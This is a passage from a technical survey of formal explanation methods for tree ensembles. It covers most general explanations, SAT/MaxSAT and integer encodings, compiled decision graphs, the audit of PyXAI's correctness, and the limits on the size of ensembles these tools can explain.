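The forest approves an applicant exactly when the numbers of missed payments and defaults add up to at most 1. For an applicant with neither, the AXp contains both features. If the procedure widens the range for missed payments first, it gets the rule "at most one missed payment and no defaults", and if it starts with defaults, it gets "no missed payments and at most one default". Neither rule can be widened further without including applicants the forest rejects.

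Order can also matter on Iris if the procedure starts from all the features instead of an AXp, a variant that Izza and colleagues suggest for finding the AXp and the ranges together. It drops every feature whose range grows to the whole domain. For the versicolor flower, widening sepal width and petal width first removes both and leaves "petal length from 2.45 to 4.75". Widening petal length first gives

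petal length at least 2.45, sepal width below 2.95, petal width below 1.7

The longer petals are now allowed, but only on flowers with narrow sepals and petals. Izza and colleagues write that the remaining features in this variant form an AXp, but in this example they do not, because a petal length of 4.0 is enough by itself.

### The most general explanation

If several inflated explanations are valid, a user might want the one that covers the most inputs. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025), compute it for explanations with one contiguous range per feature. They measure generality as a share of the feature space:

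coverage = Π (length of the range of feature i) / (length of its domain), over all features i

A feature outside the explanation contributes a factor of 1. If a feature's domain has no limits, the distance between its smallest and largest values in the training data is used as the domain's length. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which a solver can maximize.

The search follows the same pattern as the one for a smallest AXp. One solver finds the set of ranges with the largest coverage among those not yet excluded, and another checks it. Each counterexample excludes every set that contains it. The first set to pass the check is the most general explanation, since all sets with larger coverage have been excluded.

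The versicolor flower needs three rounds if petal length runs from 1 to 7, sepal width from 2 to 4.5 and petal width from 0 to 2.5.

| Round | Proposal | Coverage | Counterexample | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | every flower | 100% | petal length 1.4 | petal length starts at 2.45 or higher |
| 2 | petal length at least 2.45 | 76% | petal length 4.8, sepal width 3.2 | petal length ends at 4.75 or lower, or sepal width ends at 2.95 or lower |
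| 3 | petal length from 2.45 to 4.75 | 38% | none | – |

The alternative with three features covers only 20%. But which rule covers more depends on the feature domains. One mistyped petal length of 20 in the training data would widen that domain, lowering the short rule's coverage to 12% and raising the three-feature rule's to 24%. The loop would then return the three-feature rule, although the paper's definition requires the features of a most general explanation to form an AXp. The rule would still be correct, but it would mention sepal width and petal width, which occur in no AXp of this flower.

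Izza and colleagues also offer a version of the measure that uses the share of training examples in each range instead of the range's length, so a single outlier does not distort it. This version still multiplies the shares as if the features were independent, which petal length and petal width are not.

### Two SAT encodings and an integer program

The entailment check uses the existing encodings of the trees. The formula that generates proposals is new, and Izza and colleagues compare three versions of it.

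The direct MaxSAT encoding has a Boolean variable for every possible range of every feature. A range must include the interval that contains the instance's value. If that is the e-th of q intervals, the range can start in e places and end in q − e + 1, so the feature has e × (q − e + 1) variables. Petal width in the majority-vote forest has four intervals, and a flower in the lowest one has four possible ranges. With 501 intervals and an instance in the middle one, there are 63,001. Each variable's weight is the logarithm of the range's share of the domain. To exclude a counterexample, the formula requires at least one feature's range to leave out the counterexample's interval, which rules out that feature's variables for ranges that contain the interval.

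The paper's constraint allows *at most* one range per feature, but it should require exactly one. A share is never above 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and a solver could get the highest total by choosing no range at all.

The bounds-based encoding adds variables for the two ends of a range, such as "petal width ends at 0.75 or lower". The constraints in the table above then become single clauses. The variables for whole ranges remain because the objective uses their weights, but the two ends now determine their values.

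The integer program is a direct translation of the bounds-based encoding. Each Boolean variable becomes a number that must be 0 or 1, and each clause becomes a linear inequality.

Izza and colleagues tested all three on majority-vote forests for 12 numerical datasets, with 25 instances per dataset and a 15-minute limit per instance. RC2 solved the MaxSAT versions and Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved the integer program. Times are averages in seconds, with the number of timeouts in brackets.

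| Dataset | Features | Coverage after ordinary widening | Largest coverage | Rounds | Direct MaxSAT | Bounds MaxSAT | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine-recognition | 13 | 1.51% | 3.49% | 140.7 | 88.03 (22) | 366.51 (20) | 196.06 (0) |
| appendicitis | 7 | 5.30% | 18.44% | 62.7 | 282.10 (19) | 172.11 (11) | 97.23 (0) |
| ecoli | 7 | 3.19% | 7.15% | 19.7 | 229.92 (10) | 170.17 (2) | 54.23 (0) |
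| banknote | 4 | 11.84% | 24.11% | 8.3 | 428.67 (13) | 266.35 (1) | 20.98 (0) |
| bupa | 6 | 0.39% | 4.20% | 18.6 | 58.62 (2) | 38.54 (0) | 13.02 (0) |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 2.59% | 8.94% | 7.3 | 23.21 (0) | 10.28 (0) | 2.19 (0) |
| iris | 4 | 9.65% | 9.85% | 8.1 | 0.45 (0) | 0.65 (0) | 0.63 (0) |

The averages must leave out the timeouts, since 22 timeouts of 900 seconds on *wine-recognition* would raise the average far above 88. Across all 12 datasets, the direct encoding timed out on 68 of the 300 instances, the bounds-based one on 34 and the integer program on none. Izza and colleagues suggest that the proposal step suits integer programming because Gurobi can use linear relaxations and cutting planes, while RC2 is better at the Boolean problem of checking the trees.

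Ordinary widening took less than a second on every dataset, so searching for the largest coverage can take a hundred times as long or more. The search gained almost nothing on *iris* and *car*, but it at least doubled the average coverage on half of the datasets. For one instance in *ecoli*, the most general explanation covered 6,350 times as much space as the ordinary one, so an unlucky widening order can give a very narrow rule. For boosted trees, Izza and colleagues used only the integer program, which averaged between 0.18 and 83.84 seconds per explanation. The largest improvement was on *ann-thyroid*, where average coverage rose from 1.34% to 17.77%.

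In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features and intervals. The *Wine-recognition* dataset needs 141 rounds with only 13 features.

### Compiling instead of querying

All the methods so far run a solver for each decision. *Knowledge compilation* instead translates the whole model once into a form that makes later questions easy to answer. In *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*, Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020) worked out how to represent a forest for this purpose.

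Their explanations already had ranges. In their example, a decision tree with two features outputs yes if X is from 2 to 6, or if X is below 2 and Y is at least −7. For an input with X = 3 and Y = 12, they count two explanations: "X from 2 to 6" and "X below 6 and Y at least −7". Both are maximal, since neither can be relaxed further. The only AXp is {X}, so inflating it gives only the first explanation.

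To find such rules with tools for Boolean logic, Choi and colleagues use one variable per interval and express a range by ruling out the intervals outside it. With three intervals, "X is in the second" becomes ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₃, and "X is in the first or second" becomes ¬x₃. Removing a literal therefore widens a range, so the ranges given by a prime implicant cannot grow.

The requirement that X lies in exactly one interval also can't simply be added to the formula, because then hardly any term would be an implicant. For example, a term about only X allows two of Y's interval variables to be true together, which violates the requirement for Y. Choi and colleagues instead make the requirement a premise, so the formula becomes "if every feature lies in exactly one interval, then the model outputs yes". They note that XPlainer doesn't need this precaution because it only uses a solver to check whether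 formulas are satisfiable.

For a whole forest, the paper combines the trees' formulas with a majority gate and proposes compiling the result into an ordered binary decision diagram, a graph that tests variables in a fixed order and shares identical parts. It gives no measurements, so it does not show how large such a diagram would become.

### One circuit per class

In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) build a circuit for each class of a majority-vote forest. The circuit's inputs are conditions on the features, its gates are ANDs and ORs, and its output is true exactly when the class receives at least as many votes as every other class. RFxpl's formula can't serve as such a circuit because it also contains variables for votes and counts. If these variables have the wrong values, the formula is false even for an input that belongs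 to the class.

The construction has three steps:

1. Write each tree's vote for a class as a circuit over the features.
2. Feed these circuits into a sorting network like the ones in RFxpl, with an OR gate and an AND gate for each comparator.
3. With two classes and n trees, take output ceil(n/2). With more classes, compare the class with each rival and join the results with AND.

The comparison with a rival class counts votes as RFxpl does. The network has 2n inputs, and its n-th output is true exactly when the class gets at least as many votes as the rival.

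In the heart-disease forest, Yes needs two of the three votes, and the resulting circuit is equivalent to

chest pain ∧ (blocked arteries ∨ (poor circulation ∧ weight above 75))

When classes tie on an input, the input satisfies the circuit of each tied class. An explanation from one of these circuits therefore guarantees only that the circuit's class is among the winners, and the forest's tie-breaking rule might still select another class. Using output n + 1 for rival classes that win ties would fix this. Ji and Darwiche found that less than 1% of their instances were tied.

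These circuits are quick to build, and their size grows only slightly faster than the number of trees. Because they are quick to build, they cannot make explanations easy to compute unless P = NP.

### Complete and general reasons

To make explanations easy, Ji and Darwiche turn the circuits into *decision graphs*, which are like decision trees except that several branches may lead to the same node. They require that no path tests a feature for values that earlier tests on the path have ruled out, so every path describes possible inputs.

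From such a graph, one can read off the *complete reason* for a decision. This is a formula built from the instance's own feature values, and it is true exactly when the values that stay fixed guarantee the decision. The rule for yes-or-no tests works upward from the leaves:

- A leaf with the predicted class gives "true" and any other leaf gives "false".
- At a test, take the formula from the branch the instance follows. Join it by AND with "the other branch's formula, or this feature stays fixed".

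The second part reflects that an input can enter the other branch only if the tested feature changes. For the patient who weighs 80, a decision graph for Yes can test chest pain, arteries, circulation and weight in that order. The rule then gives these formulas:

| Test | Formula at this point |
|---|---|
| weight above 75 | weight |
| circulation | circulation ∧ weight |
| arteries | arteries ∨ (circulation ∧ weight) |
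| chest pain | chest pain ∧ (arteries ∨ (circulation ∧ weight)) |

The last line is the complete reason. The minimal sets of features that make it true when fixed are {arteries, chest pain} and {circulation, chest pain, weight}, the two AXps found earlier. The minimal sets that make it false when released are {chest pain}, {arteries, circulation} and {arteries, weight}. These are the CXps, which Ji and Darwiche call *necessary reasons*.

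Computing the size of the smallest CXp takes one more pass. Each feature counts as 1, an AND takes the smaller of its two numbers, and an OR adds them, which works because the two sides of an OR never share a feature. Here the OR of the arteries and the circulation–weight part gives 2, chest pain counts as 1, and the AND of these gives 1. Ji and Darwiche call this size the *robustness* of the decision.

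A *general reason* allows sets of values, as inflated explanations do, whereas a complete reason refers only to the instance's own values. In Ji and Darwiche's example, a model classifies a patient as at risk of a disease. She is over 55 and overweight, with blood type A. One AXp consists of her age and blood type, and the general reason shows that being over 55 with blood type B would also be enough for the same decision.

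General reasons also give more information about how to change a decision. An ordinary CXp contains Susan's weight and blood type, but some changes to both leave the prediction unchanged. For example, she would still be classified as at risk with a low weight and blood type AB. The general version gives conditions such as "blood type A or B, or a weight that is not normal", and any change that violates one of these conditions changes the prediction.

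### Compilation times and forest sizes

Ji and Darwiche compare their first, less tractable circuits with earlier work on *algebraic decision diagrams*. Murtovi, Bainczyk and colleagues describe these as essentially decision trees whose leaves hold elements of an algebra, such as vote counts, so a program can add a forest's trees together into one equivalent diagram. Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen later built an equivalent decision tree more than ten times faster (*An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, 2025).

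On 19 datasets, with up to 100 trees of depth 4, Ji and Darwiche built the circuits for all classes in at most 7.11 seconds. The diagrams had taken up to 3,297 seconds. For *waveform-21*, the circuits have 2,202 nodes and the diagram has almost 34 million. The diagrams were smaller on only four simple datasets. With 1,000 trees, the slowest compilation took 323.9 seconds and produced 3.8 million nodes.

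These figures overstate the new method's advantage. Ji and Darwiche copied the times for the diagrams from the 2025 paper instead of rerunning the programs, and the two outputs aren't directly comparable. A diagram classifies an input by following a single path, while the first circuits do little more than write out the vote count as gates. The decision graphs are a fairer comparison, and they took much longer than the first circuits. On *ring*, with 25 trees, the graph for one class took 512 seconds, compared with 151 for the whole diagram. On *banknote*, with 100 trees, the graph for one class took 14 seconds, compared with 64 for the diagram.

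The table shows the decision graphs for eight of the datasets. Compilation times and node counts are averages per class, and the last two columns are averages per instance.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Trees | Compilation (s) | Nodes | Number of AXps | Time to list all AXps (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | 4 | 2 | 100 | 14.4 | 1,783 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
| phoneme | 5 | 2 | 64 | 287.9 | 46,577 | 2.9 | 0.0004 |
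| shuttle | 9 | 7 | 50 | 125.9 | 29,637 | 3.8 | 0.0015 |
| magic | 10 | 2 | 32 | 502.0 | 437,864 | 6.0 | 0.04 |
| wine-recognition | 13 | 3 | 25 | 3,154.9 | 2,560,011 | 40.3 | 1.30 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 3 | 100 | 2,227.6 | 293,176 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| waveform-21 | 21 | 3 | 9 | 156.1 | 341,053 | 44.6 | 0.71 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 16 | 454.7 | 581,795 | 761.0 | 77.25 |

Ji and Darwiche compiled forests of at least 50 trees for 12 of the 19 datasets. For the others they used 9 to 32 trees, on a server with 256 GB of memory. They have no useful bound on the size of the graphs. The number of trees is a poor guide to size, since the 100 trees for *banknote* give a far smaller graph than the 9 trees for *waveform-21*.

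On every dataset, changing fewer than two features on average was enough to change a decision. This is consistent with the smallest CXps that Izza and colleagues found for majority-vote forests in 2026.

### Choosing between a solver and a compiled forest

Compiling a forest saves time only if it is then used to answer many questions. We can roughly compare the two approaches on *Ann-thyroid*, because Ji and Darwiche's forest and the one that Izza and colleagues used in 2023 both have 100 trees of depth 4 and about 2,100 nodes. Compiling all three classes takes about 6,700 seconds. RFxpl finds one AXp in 0.20 seconds on a laptop, so it could explain about 33,000 predictions in that time. Retraining the forest requires compiling it again.

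The solver is the better choice for finding one reason for one decision. It also handles weighted votes and boosted trees, which Ji and Darwiche's circuits do not cover, although Murtovi and colleagues mention their earlier compiler for boosted trees. They also warn that compiling large models can require a lot of computation.

Compilation is more useful to an auditor who needs every explanation of many decisions by the same forest. Once the *ann-thyroid* graphs exist, listing all the AXps of a prediction takes about 0.03 seconds. A solver would have to find them one by one and then prove that none are missing. Even on a compiled forest, listing is slow when a prediction has hundreds of explanations, and it takes 77 seconds per instance on *ionosphere*.

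## 2025–2026: Whether the tools' explanations are correct

A solver's proof about a formula applies to the model only if the formula describes the model exactly and the program around the solver has no bugs. In November 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, an audit of PyXAI, CRIL's Python library for explaining decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. PyXAI's developers write on its website that correctness is paramount in the high-risk applications they have in mind.

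The auditors have a stake in the result because they maintain two competing programs, RFxpl and XReason (the MaxSAT program for boosted trees and weighted-vote forests). But anyone can check their most serious kind of finding by running the model on the counterexample.

### The audit and the reply

The entailment check is enough to test an AXp or a CXp. Running it on the whole set of features shows whether the set is sufficient, and rerunning it with one feature left out at a time shows whether that feature is redundant. The audit counts insufficient explanations separately from redundant ones.

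Izza and colleagues report that PyXAI returned both kinds for majority-vote forests and boosted trees. For boosted trees, the failures they describe are CXps that contain unneeded features or do not change the prediction.

PyXAI's developers responded in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*. They accept that the program handled ties incorrectly in forests with two classes and that this made some of its explanations wrong. Suppose a forest has four trees and predicts No on a tie. If the formula treats a tie as Yes, a set of features that guarantees only two Yes votes counts as an explanation for Yes. But the forest predicts No for any input that has those features and splits the trees two to two.

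According to the developers, the audit's figures suggest that such cases are rare, and they would probably be rarer still with more trees. An odd number of trees rules them out, because two classes cannot tie. With an even number, ties may matter more than their frequency in the data suggests. An AXp often guarantees only just enough votes, so even an explanation for an untied instance can cover a tied input.

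The developers attribute the much more numerous complaints about redundancy to a difference in definitions. PyXAI builds its explanations from the conditions in the trees, such as "age above 5", whereas the auditors fix each feature to the instance's own value. The reply gives an example with two features, a patient's age and whether the patient has had a certain vaccine. The model allows a medication if

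(age > 5 and age ≤ 30) or (age > 5 and not vaccinated)

For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, PyXAI can return either of the two bracketed conditions. The auditors' definition allows only {age}, because fixing the age at 25 guarantees the prediction. They count the second condition, "above 5 and not vaccinated", as redundant because it also mentions the vaccine. But that condition also guarantees the prediction for an unvaccinated patient of 40, to whom "aged 25" does not apply.

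Conditions can also reveal a fault in the model. A doctor may see nothing wrong with "the patient is 25", but "older than 5 and at most 30" shows that the model would give the medication to a child of six. The developers point out that the auditors have published methods for finding more general explanations. But those methods usually start from an AXp, so here they would widen the age range and still leave out the vaccine.

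The two definitions also give different CXps. Under the auditors' definition, {age} is the only one. Under PyXAI's, there are two: lowering the age to 5 or less, or raising it above 30 and vaccinating the patient. The second includes an extra feature, but it specifies the direction in which the values have to change.

This difference can explain why an AXp contains redundant features, but not why it is insufficient. The instance's values satisfy every condition in its explanation, so if those conditions guarantee the prediction, fixing the features to those values does too. Any AXp that failed the auditors' entailment check was therefore wrong under both definitions.

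### Conditions that contradict each other

In their reply, the developers also argue that the CXps were incorrect because the auditors ran PyXAI without its *domain theory*. PyXAI treats each condition as a Boolean variable and relies on this theory, a set of constraints, to link the conditions. For example, the theory for one loan model in PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons*, a page of worked examples, includes the constraint that an income above 30 (thousand dollars) is also above 20.

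Consider three trees that vote on a loan application:

- Tree 1 votes Yes if income is above 20.
- Tree 2 votes Yes if income is at most 30.
- Tree 3 votes Yes if the applicant has a permanent job.

An applicant with an income of 33 and a permanent job gets Yes from trees 1 and 3. With a permanent job, the prediction is Yes at any income, because every income is above 20 or at most 30. Therefore {job} is the only AXp and the only CXp.

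Without the theory, the solver can make "above 20" false while keeping "above 30" true. Trees 1 and 2 then vote No, so the program reports changing the income as a CXp, although no income changes the decision. The same impossible input forces the program to add "income above 20" to the AXp. A missing theory can thus make an AXp too long and a CXp wrong, but it cannot make an AXp insufficient, because the AXp must then hold for impossible inputs as well as possible ones.

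The PyXAI developers report that the program returns a different, correct CXp for the audit's random-forest example once it uses the theory, and that the incorrect CXp for boosted trees also disappears. They object that one cannot judge an algorithm against a specification it was not written for.

That objection is reasonable for the redundancy figures, but less so for the wrong CXps. The program needs the theory to give correct results, but applies it only if users supply the feature types. Two newer functions, which look for explanations that cover as many inputs as possible, stop with an error if the types are missing. The same check in the CXp functions would have prevented the wrong CXps.

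The theory also matters for categorical features. In the credit dataset on the page of worked examples, four categorical features become 28 yes-or-no columns. If the columns were independent, they would allow about 268 million combinations, but only 3 × 14 × 8 × 3 = 1,008 are possible because each feature has exactly one value. RFxpl and XReason include such constraints in their formulas by default.

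PyXAI's developers corrected the tie rule and published scripts that reproduce the audit's three examples. The *Release Notes* list the correction under version 1.1.1. In March 2026, Izza and colleagues still left PyXAI out of their comparison because of the audit, without mentioning the corrected version.

### When the formula describes a different model

Some mismatches come from the model's own software. XGBoost starts each prediction from an initial value, the *base score*, and then adds the trees' outputs. Versions after 1.7.3 store this value differently, and the PyXAI developers report that their program gave wrong predictions and explanations with those versions. They fixed this in PyXAI 2.0.0.

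With two classes, XGBoost converts a base score p into ln(p / (1 − p)) and adds the result to the sum of the trees. If the base score is 0.3 and the trees add up to 0.5, the total is

0.5 + ln(0.3 / 0.7) = 0.5 − 0.847 = −0.347

and the model predicts the negative class. A formula that leaves out the base score has a total of 0.5 and predicts the positive class. A base score of 0.5 converts to 0, so a test on a model with that value would not reveal the error. With several classes, the base score cancels out if every class receives the same amount.

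The voting rule can cause the same kind of failure, since the guarantees that Izza and Marques-Silva computed in 2021 hold for majority votes and not for scikit-learn's averaged probabilities. Suppose trees 1 and 2 each give approval a probability of 0.6 when x₁ = 1, and tree 3 gives it 0.9 when x₂ = 1 and 0.05 when x₂ = 0. For the instance (1, 1), both voting rules approve. Under majority voting, {x₁} guarantees this because it fixes two of the three votes. But if x₂ changes to 0, the average probability is

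(0.6 + 0.6 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.417

and scikit-learn's forest rejects the application.

The 2026 encoding for weighted votes removes this mismatch, but PyXAI users may still encounter it. Although CRIL's documentation lists scikit-learn's random forests among the supported models, PyXAI does not support weighted votes, according to Izza and colleagues. PyXAI's explanations may therefore be incorrect for a forest that uses scikit-learn's own prediction function.

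Rounding can reverse a close result. Suppose the predicted class has a score of 0.500006 and a rival has two scores, 0.300004 and 0.200004. The rival's scores add up to 0.500008, so it wins. If a text export rounds each score to five decimals, the formula compares 0.50001 with 0.30000 + 0.20000 = 0.50000, and the predicted class wins.

Even exact copies of the scores leave a small difference, because XGBoost adds them in 32-bit arithmetic and rounds after each addition. Rounding also affects the thresholds. The 32-bit number closest to 2.45 is about 2.45000005. XGBoost also converts the input to 32 bits, so a petal length of exactly 2.45 is not below the threshold. A program that compares the two numbers in 64 bits treats 2.45 as below the threshold and puts the flower in the wrong interval.

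Izza and colleagues treat all weights as exact real numbers and do not discuss rounding, and PyXAI's release notes list no safeguard against it. The entailment check could include a safety margin ε, so that a rival class counts as a winner if its total comes within ε of the predicted class's total. For 50 scores between −1 and 1, the rounding error in a 32-bit sum stays below 0.0001, so ε = 0.0002 covers the errors in both totals. Explanations might become slightly longer, and a prediction that wins by less than ε would have no explanation.

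The SMT and MaxSAT checks already take a similar precaution by counting every tie as a counterexample. But RFxpl's results are exact only if the deployed forest breaks ties in the same class order as the formula.

### Inputs that never occur

A formula can match the model perfectly and still allow combinations of feature values that no real person has. Logic determines how the thresholds of one feature are related, but links between different features, such as marital status and family role, have to come from knowledge of the data. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) learn such links from the training data and add them to the solver's query.

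The example uses a simplified version of the *adult* dataset and a boosted model of three trees. The model predicts an income of at least $50,000 for a married man with a high-school education who works in sales and whose family role is "husband". The trees' scores are 0.1063, 0.0707 and −0.0128, which add up to 0.1642. The only AXp consists of education, marital status, occupation and family role, and each of these four features is a CXp by itself.

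But every husband in the data is married. With the rule "if husband, then married", marital status is no longer needed, and the AXp shrinks to education, occupation and family role. The CXp {marital status} disappears, because changing only marital status would give an unmarried husband, which the rule excludes.

If B stands for all the background rules together, the definition of a weak AXp becomes

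for all x in the feature space that satisfy B: [xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X] → κ(x) = c

and the solver receives B as additional hard constraints. The deletion algorithm stays the same. The rules can only remove counterexamples, so every old AXp still guarantees the prediction, and it contains a new AXp that is at most as long. CXps can disappear or grow, since a change to one feature may now require a change to another.

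To find the rules, Yu and colleagues delete the class column and treat each feature value as a class to predict. A MaxSAT solver then lists the shortest "if–then" rules that have no exception in the data. Different rules can express the same clause. For example, "if married and male, then husband" is equivalent to "if male and not husband, then not married", so the program finds one and blocks the other. Users can limit the search by time, rule length or the number of rows that support a rule.

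The tests covered decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks. Yu and colleagues report shorter AXps, and their rule search performed about as well as Apriori and Eclat, two established methods for finding such rules. They also rechecked LIME, SHAP and Anchor, whose explanations often failed in the 2019 test. Excluding impossible inputs could significantly raise the share of correct explanations, so part of the 2019 failure rate came from inputs describing people who could not exist.

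The shorter explanations depend on the rules being true. The example's data has only six rows, and both people with a master's degree are women, so "if master's degree, then female" also has no exceptions. An explanation that relied on this rule could wrongly leave out sex. Yu and colleagues report which rules each explanation used so that a person can reject the explanation if a rule is wrong.

A new instance may also break a rule. If a record lists someone as both a husband and separated, no input that satisfies the rules matches both values. The solver then finds no counterexample, so these two features seem to guarantee any prediction. A program should therefore check the instance against the rules first and drop any rule the instance violates.

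### Checking the answer independently

Running the deployed model on a solver's counterexample shows whether the prediction really changes. When the solver finds no counterexample, it can record its reasoning as a proof, and a much simpler program can verify each step. An AXp with nine features would then come with one proof that the nine are enough to guarantee the prediction, and nine counterexamples, one for each feature, to show that none is redundant.

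Even a verified proof shows only that the formula has no solution. To check whether the formula matches the deployed model, one can fix every feature to its value in a test input and compare the result with the model's prediction. These tests should include ties and feature values equal to a threshold. They can reveal a mismatch, but ruling one out would require a proof that the encoding program is correct.

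Three errors described so far show why one kind of check is not enough. The first two appear in published text, and nothing suggests that the programs also contain them.

| Error | Running counterexamples on the model | Verifying the solver's proof | Comparing formula and model on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote threshold floor(n/2) for an odd number of trees | finds it | misses it | finds it |
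| The MaxSAT rule that stops the search too early | misses it | finds it | finds it if a test input triggers it |
| PyXAI's tie rule, where it makes an AXp insufficient | misses it | misses it | finds it on a tied input |

If the vote threshold is wrong, the solver returns "counterexamples" that the real forest still assigns to the predicted class. If the search stops too early, the program reports a guarantee that has no valid proof. The tie error produces a valid proof of the wrong formula.

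Izza and colleagues mention that SMT solvers can produce proofs, but they describe no proof logging in RFxpl or XReason. PyXAI's release notes don't list proof logging either. They do list unit tests from version 1.0.0 onward, but these did not prevent the tie error. For boosted trees, the SMT and MaxSAT programs return the same explanations, which is the closest thing to an independent check. This agreement is good evidence against errors in either solver, but the same research group wrote both encodings, so a misunderstanding of the model shared by both could go unnoticed.

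## How large an ensemble the tools can explain in 2026

Most published tests use public tabular datasets with at most 64 features. The main exception for boosted trees is an experiment in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026). It explained models trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 features (28 × 28 pixels) and ten classes.

The table lists the largest settings for each approach. The values in a row are maxima and may come from different models.

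| Approach | Tested by | Trees | Depth | Features | Classes | Time limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT, boosted trees | Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) | 50 per class | 4 | 60 | 11 | none | all finished, slowest 25 minutes |
| SAT, majority vote | Izza and Marques-Silva | 100 | 8 | 64 | 26 | none given | slowest 15 seconds |
| SAT, majority vote | Audemard and colleagues | 85 | 8 | 100,000 | 2 | 10 minutes | AXps found, smallest AXps for only 10 instances |
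| MaxSAT, boosted trees | Izza and colleagues | 50 per class | 4 | 64 | 11 | 5 minutes | no timeouts reported |
| MaxSAT, weighted vote | Izza and colleagues | 50 per class | 6 | 64 | 11 | 5 minutes | no timeouts reported |
| MaxSAT, boosted trees on MNIST | Hu and colleagues | 100 per class | 4 | 784 | 10 | 2 hours | 8 of 100 timed out |
| MaxSAT, boosted trees on MNIST | Hu and colleagues | 30 per class | 6 | 784 | 10 | 2 hours | 13 of 100 timed out |
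| Answer set programming, majority vote | *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* | 100 | 6 | not given | 2 | 100 seconds | 42% of AXp searches unfinished |

Compiled decision graphs have a different limit, because the cost lies in building the graph once and not in each explanation.

### What makes a model harder to explain

Each extra level of depth can double the number of paths in a tree. Three of the digit models have similar numbers of distinct paths but different shapes, so comparing them helps separate the effect of depth from the effect of size.

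| Trees per class | Depth | Distinct paths | Average MaxSAT time (s) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4 | 10,145 | 2,853 | 96.6% |
| 20 | 6 | 10,444 | 3,025 | 95.7% |
| 40 | 5 | 10,984 | 3,431 | 96.5% |

The times track the number of paths rather than the depth, so greater depth seems to increase them mainly by adding paths. Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones, but that choice did not speed up the MaxSAT solver here.

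Explanation time grows faster than the number of trees. At depth 4, going from 70 to 90 trees per class adds 27% more paths and 56% more time. With 100 trees per class, the average time rises to 4,940 seconds, excluding the eight explanations that timed out.

An explanation must rule out every class other than the predicted one. In a boosted model, each MaxSAT objective compares the trees of only two classes, so a new class adds another problem of roughly the same size. A digit has nine other classes to rule out and 784 features, so one explanation can require up to 7,056 MaxSAT problems. Even if the 70-tree model needed all of them, each would take only about 0.4 seconds, so much of the solving time comes from the number of problems. Izza and colleagues expect the solver's time to grow faster than the number of classes, but none of these experiments varies that number on the same data, so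 the rate of growth has not been measured.

The number of distinct thresholds determines how many intervals the formula has to describe. For example, two majority-vote forests each have 100 trees of depth at most 6, ten features and two classes, but *mofn-3-7-10* has yes-or-no features and *magic* has numerical ones.

| Dataset | Nodes | Variables | Clauses | AXp time (s) | CXp time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
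| mofn-3-7-10 | 8,776 | 2,926 | 8,646 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| magic | 9,840 | 29,530 | 66,776 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The forests are similar in size, but *magic* needs ten times as many variables. The datasets also differ in other ways, so thresholds may not explain the whole difference in time.

The number of features limits how many entailment checks the deletion algorithm makes, but the algorithm can need far fewer checks than there are features. The forest for *Dorothea*, the dataset with 100,000 features, had 71 trees with depth at most 8. It contained at most 71 × 255 = 18,105 tests, so at least 81,895 features never occurred in it. A program can drop these features without calling a solver.

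### The limits that the developers state

In March 2026, Izza and colleagues recommended their SAT and MaxSAT tools for ensembles with trees of depth up to 6 and up to 100 trees per class. They call this the standard configuration of most tree-ensemble software. They write that from a depth of about 8 to 10, the encoding has too many literals to be tractable with any solver.

The 2021 experiments contradict the depth limit for majority-vote forests. The forest for *letter* had 100 trees of depth 8 and 44,304 nodes. The trees were nearly full, with about 222 of a possible 256 leaves each, so the formula was unlikely to be small. RFxpl still needed at most 6.91 seconds per explanation. Audemard and colleagues also computed AXps for forests of depth up to 8.

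Depth 8 may well be too deep for ensembles that sum scores, but the tests stop at depth 6. The recommended number of trees is also higher than the 50 per class that Izza and colleagues tested in their boosted trees and weighted-vote forests.

The recommended range is too generous for large inputs. The digit models fall within it, but the explanations that finished took an average of 82 minutes with 100 trees per class at depth 4, and 86 minutes with 30 trees per class at depth 6. Limits on depth and number of trees alone are therefore a poor guide to explanation time for a model with hundreds of features and many classes.

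The two main libraries have different default settings. XGBoost limits depth to 6, and its scikit-learn interface runs 100 rounds, which gives 100 trees per class when there are more than two classes. These settings match the upper end of the recommendation. Scikit-learn's random forest also has 100 trees by default but doesn't limit their depth, so each tree grows until its leaves are pure or too small to split.

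This matters more when the training set is large. A tree cannot have more leaves than training rows, so a tree grown without limits on data from a hundred patients stays small. With tens of thousands of rows, it may have thousands of leaves, many more than the trees for *letter*. None of the experiments in the table covers forests with trees that large.

Izza and colleagues defend the size of the ensembles they tested by arguing that larger ones would not have been more accurate. That is a fair argument for their benchmarks, although the accuracy of the digit models rose slightly, from 96.6% with 70 trees per class to 97.0% with 100. They acknowledge that larger ensembles could be a problem on datasets that need them.

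In their own results for majority-vote forests, checking robustness took longer on average than computing an AXp on 27 of the 31 datasets, including *texture*, where it took 2.70 seconds against 0.93. A robustness check is a verification task that tests whether changing a limited number of features can alter a prediction. These results don't support their advice that verification takes much less computation than explanation.

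### RC2 and OR-Tools

The practical limit also depends on the solver. OR-Tools was generally faster than RC2 at finding smallest CXps. Izza and colleagues found the two about equal on small weighted-vote forests, but RC2 slowed down noticeably as depth and the number of classes increased. On boosted trees, OR-Tools' times also varied less.

The comparison covers only smallest CXps, so it gives no reason to replace RC2 in the search for ordinary explanations. Izza and colleagues also tried making fewer calls by using a version of QuickXplain for AXps, but they saw no benefit in their first results and returned to deleting one feature at a time.

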